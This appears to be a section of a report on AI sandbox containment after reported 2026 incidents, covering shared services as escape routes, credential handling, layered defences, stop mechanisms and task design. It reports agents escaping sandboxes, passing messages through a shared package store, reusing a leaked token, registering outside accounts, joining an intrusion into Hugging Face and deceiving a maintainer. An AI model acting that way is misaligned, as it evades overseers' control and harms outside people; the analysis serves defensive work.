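Blocking a sandbox's direct internet connections is not enough if it can reach another machine that has internet access. OpenAI's sandbox could do this through the package store, which OpenAI had introduced partly as a precaution, so that agents could install software without contacting public registries themselves. Security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic isolation failure, because agents that were supposed to be separate shared a component with network access.

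The store gave agents a route out and a place to leave messages, and OpenAI's repair in early July did not block either for long. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, but by 8 July agents had found another way through. Withdrawing the shared credential did not stop the messages either because, according to OpenAI, agents could create the folders without logging in.

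A safer design would give each sandbox its own read-only copy of packages chosen in advance and, when the run ended, delete everything the agent had written. Agents would then have no shared place to write, and no service would fetch anything for them. OpenAI has not described its replacement in that much detail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and its later technical report adds that the company is isolating, restricting or replacing those that agents can still reach. Anthropic has also retired some shared internal services.

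The internet can itself be a shared service. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. Separate sandboxes could not prevent this as long as both agents could use the same website.

Sealing a sandbox can also make an agent more likely to try to get out, because the agent can't finish a task that needs something the sandbox blocks, as OpenAI's spreadsheet task did in May. An operator who closes a connection therefore also has to check which tasks relied on it.

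### Credentials outside the sandbox

Anthropic's rules for outside testers also require that the API keys for the model stay outside the sandbox. For example, the harness can send its requests to a relay outside the sandbox, which adds the key and forwards them only to the model. An agent could then search every file and running program in the sandbox without finding the key. It might still misuse the relay to make extra model calls, but it could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

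Hugging Face's dataset servers had a similar weakness, although they were not sandboxes for agents. They processed files from strangers while holding credentials for other internal systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws that had let the intruder run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened its admission controls, the checks a cluster makes before running a program. These could refuse any program that requests privileged access to its host machine, the method agents used to gain a foothold in one cluster. But the disclosure lists no reduction in the credentials available to the dataset servers. Replacing stolen credentials ends the current intrusion, but a later intruder could do less damage if such servers held no powerful credentials.

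### Independent layers

Anthropic acknowledges that the tests in its July disclosure relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, so a single wrong setting gave the agents internet access. OpenAI had more than one layer, but the package store was an approved exception to its network controls.

The number of containment layers matters less than whether they can fail together. Suppose three layers each have a 1% chance of containing a flaw that agents can find. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Now suppose one administrator account controls all three, and agents have a 0.1% chance of taking it over. The chance of a breach rises to about one in a thousand, and adding a fourth layer under the same account would barely reduce it.

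OpenAI's August plan puts one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set at the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. The plan assumes that agents may take over a machine or even a whole cluster, and is designed to leave them few ways out. Horatau's main criticism was that OpenAI had not built the earlier sandbox on this assumption.

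OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the strengthened boundaries. It groups the weaknesses they found into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. All three resemble what agents did in July. The findings are good evidence that no single barrier deserves full trust.

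A test of this kind reveals only the flaws that the testing model can find. OpenAI had tested and validated the July sandbox too, and agents then broke out through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to use the same model they are about to evaluate. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This matches the test to the model's ability but relies on its honesty, because the sandbox would look secure if the model found a way out and didn't report it.

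### Stopping a run

If every barrier fails, staff need to be able to stop the agents quickly. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the plan, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt model output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

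Those 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. OpenAI's targets for sending an alert and ruling out a false alarm add up to an hour, so the final step could account for about 1% of the total delay. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff understood the alert and let the run continue. The automatic stop matters more in such cases because it doesn't require anyone to make a decision. Either kind of stop may leave in place programs or accounts that agents have already set up elsewhere.

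### Changing the task

Operators can also give agents less reason to test the barriers by making sure their tasks can be solved. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. A tester can check solvability by running a known solution in the finished environment. The check has to continue during the run because a target may go offline, as one did for Anthropic's internal research model.

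Faulty tasks are common enough to justify repairing them. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. The evidence that repairs would reduce overreach is less direct, because OpenAI's unsolved tasks were also its hardest, and some of AISI's agents overreached on a task they could have solved.

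Solvability checks also conflict with one purpose of a capability test, finding out whether a model can do something nobody has done before. Removing the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks would leave 700, and a model that solved 400 of those would score 57% instead of 45%. The test could no longer detect a legitimate solution to a removed task. A developer could keep unsolved tasks in a separate set and run them under tighter containment.

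Anthropic's rules require every prompt to state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. Limits should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the agent to mistake a real website for part of a simulation.

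Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents their scope keeps them within it. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder close to the harmful action usually stopped Mythos 5, but a reminder placed earlier worked less well. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt named the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The prompt did not explain how agents could use the open internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside providers. The ExploitGym agents had a clearer rule about which flaw to use but still looked for other routes.

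An agent also needs a way to report that it is stuck. The replays support this more strongly, since Anthropic's research model always quit when it could do so without penalty soon after losing its target. OpenAI has announced that it is expanding its use of training graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but it has not reported how much this reduces overreach. In a capability test, an easy exit may lower the score of a model that would have succeeded with more effort, so testers should count early exits separately from failures.

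### Realism and isolation

AISI left internet access enabled partly to make its evaluations realistic, and says that doing so was common practice in evaluations of advanced models. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI has gone further towards isolation by giving the models a stored copy of the web instead. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) says OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. OpenAI cannot fix weaknesses in that infrastructure because it belongs to others.

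A stored copy of the web lets a model practise searching and reading, but it can't fully reproduce registering an account, exchanging messages with a stranger or using a service that changes in response. A sealed test may therefore understate what a model could do with live access, and it can miss how the model would treat real people. AISI would not have discovered that Mythos 5 would deceive a software maintainer if the agent had been unable to reach one. Developers could estimate part of the gap by running harmless tasks in both settings and comparing the results.

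Simulated people and websites can partly replace real ones in training. But training on them, or on a stored copy of the web, might teach a model to assume that unfamiliar sites are simulated, as Anthropic suspects happened with Mythos 5. The evidence for this effect is weak, so it justifies testing for the effect but not reconnecting training to the internet.

Isolation also takes time and staff. OpenAI says meeting its new requirements has caused great cost and delay to its research. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, mostly before the July incidents came to light.

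AISI argues that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This is hard to dispute when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 99.9% chance of respecting a boundary, the chance that all of them would respect it would be only about 30%. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, one because it was "clearly unethical", but the others continued.

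Anthropic emphasizes the model itself more, and points out that containment doesn't address why a model takes a dangerous action. On this view, a model should behave well even when every other safeguard has failed. That matters most in ordinary use, where an agent may need access to its user's email, files and the web, so nobody can seal it off completely.

A sandbox's designers can assume that the model will try to get out, while those training the model assume that the sandbox will leak. These assumptions are compatible, but they would conflict if a developer treated good behaviour as a reason to loosen containment. Anthropic doesn't do this in its rules for outside testers. When an evaluation needs internet access, the company considers whether testers can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. The decision to allow access therefore depends on monitoring, which has its own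 gaps.

### What is in place

The latest detailed accounts date from different months, so some unfinished work may since have been completed.

| Organisation | In operation, by its own account | Unfinished when announced |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, November** | Offline frontier training; automatic stop on internet access; halt within 35 seconds | Safety cases for training runs |
| **Anthropic, August** | Outbound traffic blocked by default; stronger sandboxes for high-risk hacking tests; rules for outside testers | Review of some paused training environments |
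| **AISI, August** | Fine-grained network controls outside hacking tests | The same controls in hacking tests; extra task checks |
| **Hugging Face, July** | Flaws closed; affected credentials replaced; stricter admission controls | Wider replacement of credentials |

OpenAI's August report lists its measures under "Changes made", but describes several, including the shutdown tools, as still in development. Many workloads for its Astra models were still paused then, waiting for staff to move them to the new environments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as an aspirational standard.

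None of the four organisations appears to have published the results of an outsider's attempt to break its new containment. METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents behaved in July, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings about the intrusion. Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists. All of this work examined the incident rather than the rebuilt defences.

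The organisations' own checks are informative but limited. Anthropic scanned transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It found that models had exploited several misconfigurations, but had not compromised any outside system by doing so. OpenAI ran a harder test by attacking its own sandboxes, and it found ways through them.
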